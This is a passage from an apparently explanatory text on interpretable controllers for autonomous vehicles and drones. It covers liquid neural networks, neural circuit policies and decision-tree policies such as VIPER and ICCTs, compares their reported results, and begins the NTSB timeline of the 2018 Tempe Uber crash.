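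The car's computer solves the equation in small steps, six for each camera frame, at 30 frames per second. Each step replaces x_i with a weighted average of its old value, its resting value and the E values of its open synapses, so x_i can't drift outside the range of those numbers. Hasani had to clip the internal values of two rival networks to between −5 and 5 because nothing else stopped those values from growing during a long drive.

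### Wiring borrowed from a worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* finds food and avoids danger with about 300 neurons. In *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (2018), Lechner and two colleagues reused the worm's reflex circuit for backing away from a tap as a controller. NCPs instead keep only the general layout of the worm's nervous system. The 32 image features serve as sensory neurons and feed 12 interneurons. These feed 6 command neurons, which feed a single motor neuron whose value becomes the steering command. The interneurons, command neurons and motor neuron make up the 19 neurons.

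A program draws the individual connections at random, under these rules:

1. Connect each sensory neuron to a fixed number of randomly chosen interneurons, and each interneuron to a fixed number of randomly chosen command neurons.
2. If a neuron in the receiving layer still has no input, give it as many connections as the others in its layer have on average.
3. Add a fixed number of connections between randomly chosen command neurons, so that activity can circulate in that layer.
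4. Connect the motor neuron to randomly chosen command neurons.

Each connection is excitatory or inhibitory with equal probability. The network has 253 connections, about half of the 498 that its four layers would allow. Training then adjusts the constants in the neuron equation. The designers don't assign neurons roles such as "left bend", so any such role has to emerge in training, and researchers have to identify it afterwards.

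The layout seems to help the network learn. When Hasani kept the liquid neurons but wired them without the layers, the error on the training recordings rose from 0.43 to 2.12 with random wiring and to 2.41 with every neuron connected to every other.

### Recorded drives and laps of a test track

Hasani compared the NCP with three other networks. One was a feedforward convolutional network (CNN) adapted from PilotNet, with no memory of earlier frames. The other two used the same kind of convolutional layers as the NCP, followed by a 64-neuron recurrent controller. One controller was a CT-RNN, and the other was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a widely used design whose trained gates control what it remembers. All of them learned by imitation to output the curvature of the road a human had driven, and the training gave extra weight to bends.

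For the first test, which was open-loop, the team recorded about five hours of driving around Boston in dry, wet and snowy conditions, and removed lane changes, junctions and congestion. They split the recordings into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this for each part. For the second test, they drove a retrofitted Toyota Prius on a private track in a forest. The track's roads are narrower than public ones and have no lane markings, and none of the networks trained on public roads drove well there. The team therefore recorded another 94 minutes on the track and trained new networks on those recordings.

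| Network | Controller neurons | Controller connections | Trainable parameters, whole network | Squared error, Boston recordings | Squared error, track recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 1,100 | not counted | 5,068,900 | 4.28 | 6.44 |
| LSTM | 64 | 24,640 | 104,317 | 3.17 | 3.70 |
| CT-RNN | 64 | 6,112 | 85,693 | 3.43 | 4.62 |
| NCP | 19 | 253 | 80,485 | 3.22 | 5.09 |

The NCP did about as well as the LSTM on the Boston recordings. The errors varied so much between the ten parts (standard deviations of about 4) that the networks can't be ranked from the table, but the results show that a controller with 19 neurons can match one with 64 on this task.

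Some size comparisons need care. The whole NCP network is 63 times smaller than the CNN, a figure Yuan (2020) also gives in a news report on the published article. But that CNN has about 20 times as many parameters as the original PilotNet, so the NCP network is only about three times smaller than PilotNet. Yuan also reports that the NCP's controller is 970 times sparser than the LSTM's and 241 times sparser than the CT-RNN's, but Hasani's connection counts give ratios of about 97 and 24, a tenth as large.

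On the track, the car travelled at a constant 16 km/h while the network steered. Each network drove five laps with clean images, then two laps at each of three levels of random noise added to every pixel. At the highest level, the noise's standard deviation was more than half the range from black to white. Whenever the car left the road, the human driver steered it back and the team counted a crash.

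Hasani reports that the NCP withstood the noise much better than the other networks. At two places on the track, the LSTM and the CNN drove off the road under the heaviest noise, while the NCP and the CT-RNN did not. The LSTM had the lowest error on recordings from this track, so the ranking changed in closed-loop driving. The result is encouraging for the liquid neurons, but the experiment was small, with two laps per noise level and one trained network of each kind, and a working camera would not be expected to produce that sort of noise.

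### Heat maps under noise

Hasani also used VisualBackProp to check whether noise changed which parts of the image the networks responded to. For 200 frames, Hasani compared the heat maps of the clean and noisy images using the structural similarity index. This index combines differences in brightness, contrast and pattern into a single number, which is 1 for identical images. The NCP's maps changed the least. On clean images they centred on the road near the horizon, whereas the CNN's highlighted the roadsides rather than the road.

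The maps don't support Hasani's description of them as the network's "learned causal structure", because they leave out all 19 neurons. The team also trained the NCP's convolutional layers with a learning rate of 0.000025, a twentieth of the rate for the networks it was compared with, so the lower rate might explain the steadier maps. A network could also score well by highlighting the same part of every image.

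### Matching a neuron to a bend

The more original evidence is a set of maps of the 19 neurons. Hasani recorded each neuron's value during a lap and drew it as a colour along the track. A second map for each neuron showed its time constant. With so few neurons, a person can look through all the maps in minutes.

One interneuron became active and reacted faster in left turns, and another became active in right turns. One command neuron stayed active on straight road and switched off in left turns, while another made small corrections on straight road. The motor neuron reacted more slowly in turns than on straight road, which Hasani describes as caution.

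Hasani then used principal component analysis, which finds the pattern of joint activity that accounts for the most variation. A single pattern accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the NCP's neural activity, compared with 83 per cent for the CNN, 60 for the CT-RNN and 51 for the LSTM. In the NCP, this pattern separated bends from straight road.

A concentrated pattern is easier to describe, but it may not explain much in this task. The network's only output is steering, and the activity of most of its neurons rises and falls with that output. The maps look the same whether an interneuron called the "left-turn neuron" detects left bends or only carries part of a command to steer left that other neurons have already determined.

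An engineer could help separate these possibilities by holding the interneuron at its straight-road value during a left bend and checking whether the car runs wide. The driving chapter of Hasani's thesis reports no such test, although another chapter describes removing individual cells from LSTM networks to find out which ones matter. The labels also rest only on counterclockwise laps, which must contain more left turning than right, so there was less evidence for the role of the right-turn neuron.

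### What an auditor could trace

When the article came out, IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020) quoted Hasani as saying that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified". This is at least plausible for the controller. All steering passes through the 19 neurons, so the controller as a whole meets the requirement that the action depend on the readable part. An investigator could trace a wrong command back from the motor neuron to the features that produced it.

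The investigator can trace a steering decision back only as far as those features. The convolutional layers that compute them hold 79,420 of the network's 80,485 trainable parameters, leaving just over 1 per cent in the part that people can inspect. The 32 features are unlabelled numbers computed from pixels, and training shaped them to suit the controller. If the car swerved at a shadow, the investigator might find that feature 17 had jumped, but would still need to know why a shadow affects it. An NCP has a simpler rule than most networks, but its inputs lack the known meanings that offset and heading had in the hand-written steering rule.

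Having only 19 neurons is still useful because it narrows the search for a fault and lets the controller run on cheap hardware. The team's comparison doesn't show whether these neurons are easier to interpret than those of other small networks, because most of the other networks had more neurons.

### Scoring how separable the strategies are

Wang, Xiao and colleagues addressed that question in 2023 with a numerical measure of readability for networks of similar size. They wanted to know whether each neuron handles one recognizable strategy or whether strategies are mixed across several neurons. The group includes Hasani and Daniela Rus, who also worked on the original NCP.

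The method starts by running a trained policy and recording each neuron's response alongside the vehicle's true state, such as its distance from the lane centre and its heading error. It then fits a decision tree for each neuron that predicts the response from the state. Each path through the tree is a chain of conditions, such as "right of the centre and pointing left", and is treated as a strategy. A second model infers the path from the neuron's response, so an engineer could identify the current strategy when the vehicle's true state is unknown.

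Three scores then measure how cleanly the neurons separate the strategies:

- Response variance measures how much a neuron's response varies within one strategy. Lower is better.
- The mutual information gap measures whether one neuron identifies a strategy much better than any other neuron does. Higher is better.
- Modularity measures whether each neuron carries information about only one strategy. Higher is better.

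For each strategy, the mutual information gap is the difference between the information that the best neuron and the runner-up provide about whether the strategy is active, divided by the total uncertainty about whether it is active. If a strategy is active half the time, that uncertainty is 1 bit. If the best neuron then provides 0.8 bits and the runner-up 0.3, the gap is 0.5. Wang, Xiao and colleagues also correct for strategies that overlap, such as moving forward slowly and moving forward fast.

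They tested six architectures on balancing a pendulum, on making a simulated two-legged robot run, and on following a lane from camera images in VISTA, a simulator built from real recordings. The six were a fully connected network without memory; an LSTM; a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM; and three continuous-time designs, the NCP, ODE-RNN and CfC.

| Architecture | Variance, driving | Information gap, driving | Modularity, driving | Paths per neuron, driving | Information gap, running | Paths per neuron, running |
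|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.0124 | 0.135 | 0.970 | 4.88 | 0.182 | 5.66 |
| GRU | 0.0158 | 0.161 | 0.980 | 3.88 | 0.183 | 5.78 |
| LSTM | 0.0172 | 0.195 | 0.985 | 4.25 | 0.145 | 5.62 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.0151 | 0.159 | 0.977 | 5.25 | 0.188 | 6.00 |
| CfC | 0.0191 | 0.139 | 0.968 | 5.50 | 0.160 | 5.94 |
| NCP | 0.0068 | 0.390 | 0.977 | 4.12 | 0.216 | 3.94 |

In driving, the NCP had twice the information gap of any other model and less than half the variance of most, but the GRU and the LSTM had higher modularity, and the GRU's trees were slightly smaller. CfC, a later design also based on the liquid neuron, scored worst on most driving measures, so continuous-time dynamics alone don't make neurons easy to separate.

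The trees give potentially useful descriptions of some neurons. In the running robot, one neuron followed the phases of the stride, and another peaked when a foot touched down too early or the body began to flip forward. An engineer could monitor the second neuron for signs of an impending fall. In the driving network, one neuron made finer distinctions when the car was to the right of the lane centre.

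It is less clear whether people understand higher-scoring networks better. Wang, Xiao and colleagues relied on an earlier study in which people took longer over larger sets of rules and liked them less. They then checked whether networks with larger information gaps also had smaller trees. In driving, the rank correlation was between 0.66 and 0.77, which is suggestive but based on only six networks.

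The method is also partly circular. No one knows the true list of strategies for following a lane, so the list comes from trees fitted to the same neurons that it is then used to judge. The trees can use only the quantities that people chose to record. If a neuron responded to shadows, a tree limited to position and heading would describe it with the nearest rule about those two quantities. The paper acknowledges that the chosen quantities may not capture what a policy has learned, and that each tree uses data from a single moment instead of a sequence. A well-fitting tree shows when a neuron responds, but not how the response affects the steering.

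### Drones and a second liquid quantity

In *Robust Flight Navigation Out of Distribution with Liquid Neural Networks*, Chahine and colleagues (2023), from the same research group, trained liquid networks to fly drones toward a target using camera images, then tested them in surroundings that differed from the training data. This is a harder test of generalization than the Prius faced, because the team had trained the car's networks on the track where they drove. A policy that works in a new place isn't necessarily readable, however. Success rates are evidence of how much flight performance is lost by using a readable network, but not of what its neurons represent.

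Farsang and Grosu (2026), in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, returned to lane keeping with a modified neuron. In the LTC neuron, the capacitance C is fixed. Farsang and Grosu let it vary too:

dh/dt = ε × (−σ(f) × h + tanh(u) × e)

Here h is the neuron's value, e is a constant, and f and u are sums over the incoming synapses. The sum f determines how quickly the old value fades, and u determines what replaces it. The new factor ε is the inverse of the capacitance and depends on a weighted sum of the inputs. It is largest when that sum is near zero. When the sum is far from zero in either direction, ε almost vanishes and the neuron's value barely changes. Farsang and Grosu call the dynamics dual because the inputs control the neuron's speed through both f and ε.

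Researchers trained nine kinds of network, each with 19 fully connected neurons, on summer and winter driving and ran them in VISTA. They measured interpretability as the absolute correlation between each neuron's activity and the network's steering over a one-kilometre drive. The average was 0.45 in summer and 0.43 in winter for the LSTM, 0.67 and 0.66 for the original LTC neurons, and 0.65 and 0.77 for the best dual-liquid version. Noise changed the heat maps of the dual-liquid networks less than those of the others.

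All nine networks had 19 neurons but differed in interpretability, so a small number of neurons doesn't guarantee interpretable ones, at least by this measure. But Farsang and Grosu found that having few neurons helps. When they gave the simpler designs more neurons to match the dual-liquid network's parameter count, those designs became less interpretable. They suggest that having few neurons forces each one to carry meaningful information.

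But correlation with steering is a questionable measure of a neuron's meaning. A network whose 19 neurons all copied the steering command would score a perfect 1, yet examining them would not show why the car turned. A neuron that detected roadside obstacles would be far more useful to an investigator, but would score low on any drive where obstacles rarely affected the steering. The same objection applies to the 92 per cent that Hasani found in the NCP.

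The dual-liquid networks had errors of 0.139 and 0.142 on held-out recordings, compared with 0.145 for the LSTM and 0.181 for the original LTC neurons. On a second measure that gave more weight to sharp turns, the LTC neurons had the lowest error of all. Both measures are open-loop. Farsang and Grosu used the closed-loop simulator to record neural activity and did not report how often each network left the lane.

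### A controller written as an equation

All of these designs train a network and then look for meaning in its neurons. Wang, Sebastián and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Decision*, wrote down the decision process themselves. Their controller chooses among several targets and steers a drone toward one. In its simplest version, there is one value n_i for each target, which stands for the current preference for that target:

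dn/dt = Π(−n + S(PᵀP n))

velocity = v₀ × P n

Each column of P is a unit vector pointing from the drone to a target. Each entry of PᵀP is therefore the cosine of the angle between two targets, close to 1 if they lie in nearly the same direction and negative if they are more than 90 degrees apart. S amplifies its input up to a limit, and Π keeps the preferences positive and makes them sum to 1. The drone flies in the average direction of the targets, weighted by preference, at a speed governed by v₀.

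Suppose two targets have preferences of 0.6 and 0.4. Before amplification, the first target receives 0.6 + 0.4 × cos θ and the second receives 0.4 + 0.6 × cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. The difference is 0.2 × (1 − cos θ). From far away, θ might be 10 degrees and the difference only 0.003. The −n term then shrinks the first target's lead, and the drone flies between the two. As the drone gets closer, the angle widens. At 90 degrees the difference is 0.2, and with enough amplification the lead grows until the drone heads for one target. Mathematicians call this switch a bifurcation, and an engineer can calculate from the equation where it will occur.

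In simulation, Wang, Sebastián and colleagues compared this controller with established planning methods and with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Two of the planning methods got stuck between targets in symmetrical layouts. The learned policy always reached a target, but when the targets were about equally far away, its choice depended on the order in which its input listed them. The team had trained several versions of this policy and screened them for such a bias. They exposed the remaining bias by changing the order while leaving the targets in place. The studies of individual liquid neurons lack this kind of intervention. In a drone choosing between two landing sites, a preference for a position in a list would be an unintended shortcut.

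The equation-based controller split its choices about evenly between symmetrical targets and took about 0.1 milliseconds per step, a fifth of the learned policy's time. When two targets were equally near and a third was farther away but close to one of them, the controller consistently headed for that pair. The team counts this as sensitivity to the layout, though it would not help in a mission that only required reaching the nearest target.

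For flight with a camera, the controller has a preference for each of many directions in the image instead of one for each known target. A separate detector marks where targets might be. On a real quadrotor, the detector was a simple colour filter. In ten runs toward two symmetrically placed targets, the drone flew forward, then turned toward one of them at about the same point each time. Because the targets have a known colour, a person can trace every step from pixel to velocity. The framework also accepts a trained object detector, but this would bring back the problem of unlabelled image features found in the NCP.

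### How far the tests extend

The controllers in this line of work have mostly handled one task at a time. The NCP kept a slow car in its lane without traffic, and its developers present it as a component for specific tasks within a larger driving system. Wang, Xiao and colleagues covered the widest range of tasks, from a pendulum to lane following, but trained a separate policy for each and tested them all in simulation. Farsang and Grosu studied only simulated lane keeping. The liquid-network drones flew in surroundings they had not been trained in, but their only task was to fly to a target. The controller of Wang, Sebastián and colleagues also followed moving drones in simulation, and on the real quadrotor it chose between two coloured targets.

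None of these tests required a vehicle to yield at a junction, obey a traffic light or predict what a pedestrian would do. Those tasks require a controller to distinguish much more than left, right and straight ahead. It is unclear whether 19 neurons could do this and, if they could, whether a person could still tell what each neuron did.

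## Decision trees as driving policies

Researchers had to work out after training what each neuron in the 19-neuron controller stood for. A decision tree needs no such interpretation because each step compares a named input, such as the distance to the car ahead, with a threshold. The result determines the next step, and the path ends at a leaf, which holds an action or a short formula for one. Wang, Xiao and colleagues used trees to describe neurons, but in this approach the tree is the policy. Researchers either copy a trained network into a tree or train the tree directly.

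### A lane-keeping tree worked by hand

This invented tree uses the same inputs as the earlier hand-written steering rule, offset in metres and heading in degrees, again with left positive. It has three tests:

1. Is offset greater than 0.3? If yes, go to test 2. If no, go to test 3.
2. Is heading greater than 0? If yes, use leaf A. If no, use leaf B.
3. Is offset less than −0.3? If yes, use leaf C. If no, use leaf D.

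| Leaf | Situation | Steering angle |
|---|---|---|
| A | Left of centre, pointing further left | −2 − 0.5 × heading |
| B | Left of centre, pointing straight ahead or back | −4 × offset |
| C | Right of centre | −4 × offset |
| D | Near the centre | −0.5 × heading |

The car from the earlier example is half a metre too far left and pointing 2 degrees left. It passes tests 1 and 2 and reaches leaf A, which gives −2 − 1 = −3, so the car steers 3 degrees to the right, as under the original rule. The explanation consists of two comparisons and one sum. It also shows that if the car had been pointing 1 degree right, it would have reached leaf B and steered 2 degrees to the right instead of 3.

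Each leaf uses only one input, which causes two faults. Leaf A does not use the car's distance from the centre, so it still steers 3 degrees to the right when the car is a metre away, where the original rule would steer 5. The steering also jumps from 1 degree to 3 as the car drifts past 0.3 metres. Leaves with both inputs could avoid these faults but would be a little harder to read.

### Copying a network into a tree

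Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a method for copying a trained network into a tree. It works as follows:

1. Run the network and record its action in each state it reaches.
2. Fit a tree to the recordings with a standard tree-building algorithm.
3. Run the tree, and compute what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.
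4. Add these states and actions to the recordings and fit a new tree.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then keep the tree that performs best.

The third step counters the drift problem of imitation learning by showing the next tree how to recover from the current one's mistakes. An older method, DAgger, already used this loop. VIPER adds a weight for each state s:

weight(s) = V(s) − min over actions a of Q(s, a)

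Q(s, a) is the total future reward for taking action a in state s and then following the network. V(s) is the total for following the network from state s onward. The weight is therefore the reward lost by taking the worst action in that state. Suppose the network's action on an empty straight road yields a total reward of 100 and the worst action yields 98. At the road's edge, the figures might be 100 and 20. The weights are 2 and 80, so VIPER includes the edge state 40 times as often when it fits the next tree. A small tree can't copy all the network's decisions, and this weighting makes it favor those where a mistake loses the most reward.

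On the video game Pong, VIPER and DAgger both produced trees with a perfect score, but VIPER's had 769 nodes and DAgger's had 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees are still not optimal in the trade-off between size and performance.

Bastani and colleagues were more interested in proving that a policy works than in making it readable. For a simplified Pong in which a paddle must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in tests. Within each region of states, the tree's action is fixed and the ball moves in a straight line, so the next state is a linear function of the current one. The team chained these functions and used a solver to search for any starting position from which the paddle would miss.

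The solver found that the tree could make the paddle oscillate and miss the ball when the ball started near the edge of the screen. The original network didn't fail in this case, although it might have failed in others that nobody had found. The team examined the example, found a region where the tree's action was clearly poor, and added a test at the top of the tree to override it. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and keeps a minimum vertical speed. Each check took under five seconds.

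The other proofs were narrower. A tree with three nodes balanced a pole on a cart, and the team used a linear approximation of the physics to prove that the pole would stay up for the first ten time steps. For full Pong they had no model of the game's physics, so they could only calculate how much the inputs must change before the tree's action changes. This took under 3 seconds for each of five states. For a comparable neural network, a verification tool took 12 to 649 seconds on four of those states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

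All of these results apply to the tree. They would provide assurance for a vehicle controlled by the tree, but if the original network stayed in control, the tree would be only a post hoc explanation.

### Training the tree directly

Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, trained decision trees by reinforcement learning without a neural network to copy. This is difficult because ordinary training adjusts each parameter in the direction that improves the result, and a yes-or-no test gives no such direction. A slight change to the test's threshold usually has no effect, but at some point it flips the answer.

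Earlier researchers had replaced hard tests with soft ones. A soft node computes

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (w · x − b)))

where x is the list of inputs, w holds a weight for each input, b is a threshold and α sets how sharp the test is. The result, between 0 and 1, is the share of the decision that goes down the "yes" branch. Such a tree is easy to train but hard to read, because every node mixes all the inputs and every leaf contributes to the action. Researchers therefore hardened the tree after training, which could ruin it. In a lane-keeping task, Paleja and colleagues found that a soft tree's score fell from 465 to about −43,500 after hardening.

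Their Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs) are hard throughout training. Suppose the top node of the lane-keeping tree has weights of 10 for offset and 1 for heading, with b = 3 and α = 1. For the car above, the conversion goes like this:

1. The soft node computes 10 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 − 3 = 4, which gives y = 0.98.
2. Keep only the input with the largest weight, which is offset. The sum becomes 10 × 0.5 − 3 = 2, and y = 0.88.
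3. Replace y with a hard answer, "yes" if the sum is positive and "no" otherwise. The test is now simply offset > 0.3.

The policy acts on the hard answer, but training calculates its adjustments as if the soft version had produced the action. This substitution, called the straight-through trick, supplies the missing direction for those adjustments. A discarded input can also return later if its weight grows. The choice in step 2 depends on the inputs' units. If heading were in radians, the equivalent weight would be 57 and the node would select heading instead, so the inputs need comparable scales.

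Each leaf contains a linear formula for the action. The designer decides how many inputs the formula may use, and the same technique selects them. The training algorithm, soft actor-critic, also uses a neural network to estimate future reward, but the finished policy runs without that network.

### Driving scores

Paleja and colleagues tested ICCTs closed-loop in four simulated driving tasks. In one, the policy had to keep to a curving lane. In the other three, it controlled one car among 13 or 21 simulated human drivers, and the score depended on keeping all the cars' average speed near a target. The table gives average scores over five training runs, with the number of parameters in brackets. All the trees have 16 leaves.

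| Task | Tree, 1 input per leaf | Tree, 2 inputs per leaf | Tree, all inputs | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 437.6 (93) | 458.5 (125) | 476.6 (253) | 474.7 (127) | 467.9 (407) | 478.2 (69,377) |
| Single-lane ring | 121.6 (93) | 121.9 (125) | 120.7 (765) | 121.8 (151) | 121.8 (709) | 121.7 (77,569) |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,269.6 (141) | 1,280.4 (205) | 1,248.6 (2,189) | 646.4 (221) | 1,239.5 (3,266) | 1,011.9 (83,458) |
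| Figure of eight | 1,072.4 (93) | 1,088.6 (125) | 994.1 (509) | 868.4 (103) | 1,077.7 (1,021) | 1,104.3 (73,473) |

The paper's main claim is a gain of up to 33 per cent with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters. The gain comes from the multi-lane ring, where the tree with two inputs per leaf scored 33 per cent above the average of the three networks, including a small one that largely failed. The tree scored 3 per cent above the best network. The parameter reduction is relative to the largest network, which also did badly on this task. The best network was only 16 times the size of the tree.

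Still, a tree with 205 parameters matched or beat every network on this task. Readable policies did less well at lane keeping. Limiting each leaf to one input lowered the tree's score by 8 per cent of the large network's score, and limiting it to two lowered it by 4 per cent. A network with 127 parameters also outscored the tree with 125. Limiting the inputs had a larger effect in a simulated moon landing, where the tree with one input per leaf scored 190, below the 200 that counts as success, while the tree with all inputs scored 300.

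On the multi-lane ring and the figure of eight, trees with sparse leaves of two inputs each did better than trees whose leaves used all the inputs, perhaps because irrelevant inputs made training harder. A 16-leaf tree that copied the large network through DAgger's loop scored 1,113.8 on the figure of eight, the best result of all. On lane keeping, a 16-leaf tree copied with the loop scored 395, while a 256-leaf tree copied without it scored −359. The team did not test VIPER.

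Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, added a simulation of a stretch of Interstate 94 in Michigan. The car had to join from a ramp, cross busy traffic and leave at a later exit. The table gives results from ten test drives. The simulator brakes to prevent crashes, so the team counted any braking above 10 m/s² as a collision.

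| Policy | Parameters | Score | Collisions | Unsafe lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 4 leaves, 1 input each | 33 | 859 | 0 | 30 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, 2 inputs each | 49 | 911 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree, 8 leaves, 1 input each | 69 | 872 | 0 | 9 |
| Small network | 46 | 907 | 0 | 13 |
| Medium network | 862 | 901 | 0 | 0 |
| Large network | 71,426 | 897 | 1 | 2 hard brakes and 3 lane changes |

The second input per leaf made a large difference here. Without it, the four-leaf tree attempted 30 unsafe lane changes, although its score was only 6 per cent lower. Ten drives are too few to establish that any of these policies is safe, but they show that a small loss in score can accompany a serious loss in safety. In a simulation of Interstate 280 in California, two of the trees with two inputs per leaf scored significantly higher than all three networks.

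Trees of this size are also easy to check. Each leaf applies to a box of input values, and its formula is linear, so its largest and smallest outputs occur at the corners of the box. In the hand-worked tree, if offset stays within 2 metres and heading within 10 degrees, the largest steering angle in any leaf is 8 degrees. Paleja and colleagues show that the time for such checks grows only in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of inputs. Proving that the car stays in its lane would also require a model of how the car moves, like the one Bastani's team had for the ball.

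### Whether people can follow the trees

Paleja and colleagues gave 34 people a tree, the same kind of tree written out as a paragraph of rules, and a neural network. Participants calculated each one's acceleration and lane-change outputs for three sets of inputs. They were faster and more accurate with the tree than with the network, and rated the tree as more interpretable. Results were about the same for the tree and the paragraph.

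Two other predictions failed. The team expected people to improve more with practice on the tree, but accuracy was highest on the first attempt, possibly because people got tired or the first questions were easier. A picture of the traffic situation didn't make the models seem more interpretable either.

The study shows that people can carry out a tree's calculations, which is a necessary part of reading it. It didn't test whether they can do the harder job of an engineer or accident investigator, who has to notice when a rule is dangerous, such as one that changes lanes when the gap behind is too small.

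The 2022 paper also describes a demonstration with 14 small robot cars on a figure-of-eight track. A tree controlled one car while a screen highlighted the active branch and showed the speeds and positions the tree was using. This showed that a tree can run on a physical robot and that its decisions can be shown live, but the demonstration did not compare the tree's driving with a network's.

### Opaque inputs and unreadable trees

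All of these driving trees received exact positions and speeds from a simulator. A real car has to estimate them from its sensors, usually with neural networks. A tree could test pixels instead, but it would then lose the meaningful inputs that make it readable.

Bastani and colleagues faced the same problem in Pong. The network they copied used images, but the tree needed the positions and motion of the ball and paddle. They considered this reasonable for safety-critical systems because a proof needs a model of the physics in those terms anyway. That is a fair defence of the proof, but it leaves perception unexplained. If a perception network reports a gap of 40 metres when a truck is 10 metres ahead, the tree can apply a sensible rule correctly and the car will still crash. An investigator could at least see that the gap was wrong and examine the perception network, much as in a modular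 system. In terms of the three questions, the action certainly depends on the tree's inputs, but the tree does not explain the network that determines whether "gap" means the actual gap.

Size is the other difficulty. Few people could understand a tree with 769 nodes, and VIPER needed 9,757 to copy a network that makes a simulated two-legged animal run. That tree scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. *MoËT* (2019) found that the depth at which VIPER's trees stopped improving ranged from 8 levels for balancing a pole to 30 for Pong. Paleja and colleagues prove that ICCTs can approximate any continuous function, but the proof doesn't limit the number of leaves required. They also concede in the 2022 paper that harder environments may need trees too large for ordinary users, although experts could still verify them or read one part at a time.

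A decision tree with meaningful inputs can still contain tests that make little sense. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) includes a Pong tree, produced by an earlier method, that spans more than a page. One of its tests subtracts the opponent's vertical position from the ball's horizontal position. Other tests lead to the same action whether the answer is yes or no. A reader can follow every test and still have little idea how the tree plays.

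### Smaller rules and neural skills

One response is to copy less of the network. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) does this with linear policies, which are simpler than trees. Like VIPER, its method, EXPLAIN, concentrates on decisions where the choice matters, but it needs only a fixed set of recordings. This could be useful for vehicles, because VIPER has to run partly trained trees to find their mistakes. However, recordings of a competent network contain few examples of recovering from mistakes.

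EXPLAIN maximizes the copy's expected advantage, which is how much better its actions are than the network's usual behaviour, while penalizing differences between the two policies. On a pendulum task, the advantage term produced a higher average score and more consistent results than plain imitation. On a task with a car in a valley, plain imitation was enough. In a simulated trading task, the copy revealed that the original policy largely followed one rule, buying when the volume of buy orders exceeded that of sell orders. Dispoto and colleagues acknowledge that linear policies may miss more intricate behaviour, and they did not test driving.

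Emunds and colleagues instead keep neural networks for the details and use readable rules for the larger decisions. Their system, NEXUS, trains a separate network for each skill. In Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers, the rules for choosing a skill are:

1. If oxygen is low or all divers are aboard, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue the diver.
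4. Otherwise, fight.

In NEXUS, a large language model drafts the rules and each skill's reward from the game's manual, and a person checks them. An earlier method that used rules for every movement needed 16 rules with 46 conditions and checked about 24 conditions per decision. NEXUS needs 4 rules with 4 conditions and checks 3 per decision. However, these counts leave out its neural skills, which contain most of the complexity, so the comparison makes NEXUS look simpler than it is.

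The rules improved behaviour. In Seaquest, ordinary networks mostly shot enemies for points, while NEXUS rescued more divers and scored higher. When all enemies were removed from the game, the rule-based versions did better than before, and the ordinary networks did poorly. In another variant, several rules can apply at once and a learned network makes the final choice, which makes the policy more flexible but somewhat harder to read.

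The equivalent in a car would be a readable decision to overtake, followed by an opaque network that chooses the path. An investigator would know why the car was overtaking but not why it cut in too early. The label "overtake" would describe what the skill was trained to do, which may differ from what it does. So far, NEXUS has played only games, with object positions supplied. Emunds and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand it.

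### Routing by evidence

Huang (2026), in *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing*, builds the tree out of neural networks, so it can take images directly. At each node, a small network called an expert adds evidence for the possible actions, and a router chooses the next node. The probability of action k is

p_k = α_k / (α_1 + … + α_K)

where each α starts at 1 and grows as evidence for that action arrives. With four actions and no evidence, each has a probability of 25 per cent. In one navigation example, an expert added 28.3 units for the correct turn and none for the others. If that was all the evidence, the probability of the turn rose to 29.3 / 32.3, or about 91 per cent. The total also measures confidence, so the system can stop when there is too little evidence.

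Huang tested this on a simplified maze of four images. The first shows a sign pointing left or right, the next two show an empty corridor, and the last shows a junction where the agent must turn as the sign indicated. The routed network and an ordinary network both succeeded every time with a memory and about 65 per cent of the time without one. Making the network readable therefore did not lower its success rate, but the task was too easy to reveal a small loss.

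The routed network halted every time it met a kind of hazard absent from training, while the ordinary networks always hit it. But the ordinary networks had no option to halt. A fairer test would have let them stop when their confidence was low.

The routing trace is also less informative than it looks. Its two main branches, "cruising" and "evasion", have clear meanings because Huang added a training penalty that forces corridors into one and junctions into the other. When the network had a memory, it always stopped after the first expert, so the only readable step is recognizing a junction. The evasion expert then makes the important choice between left and right, using unlabelled numbers from the network's memory. The trace shows how much evidence favoured a left turn, but not whether that evidence came from the sign.

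## Planners that output maps and forecasts along with the route

To explain why a car hit someone, an investigator needs to know what the car had detected and where it predicted that person would go. Many driving systems compute this while planning a trajectory and can record it. Investigators used such a record to reconstruct an automated car's decisions in the last six seconds before a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona.

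### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, obtained the system's data from Uber and worked out this timeline:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
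| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
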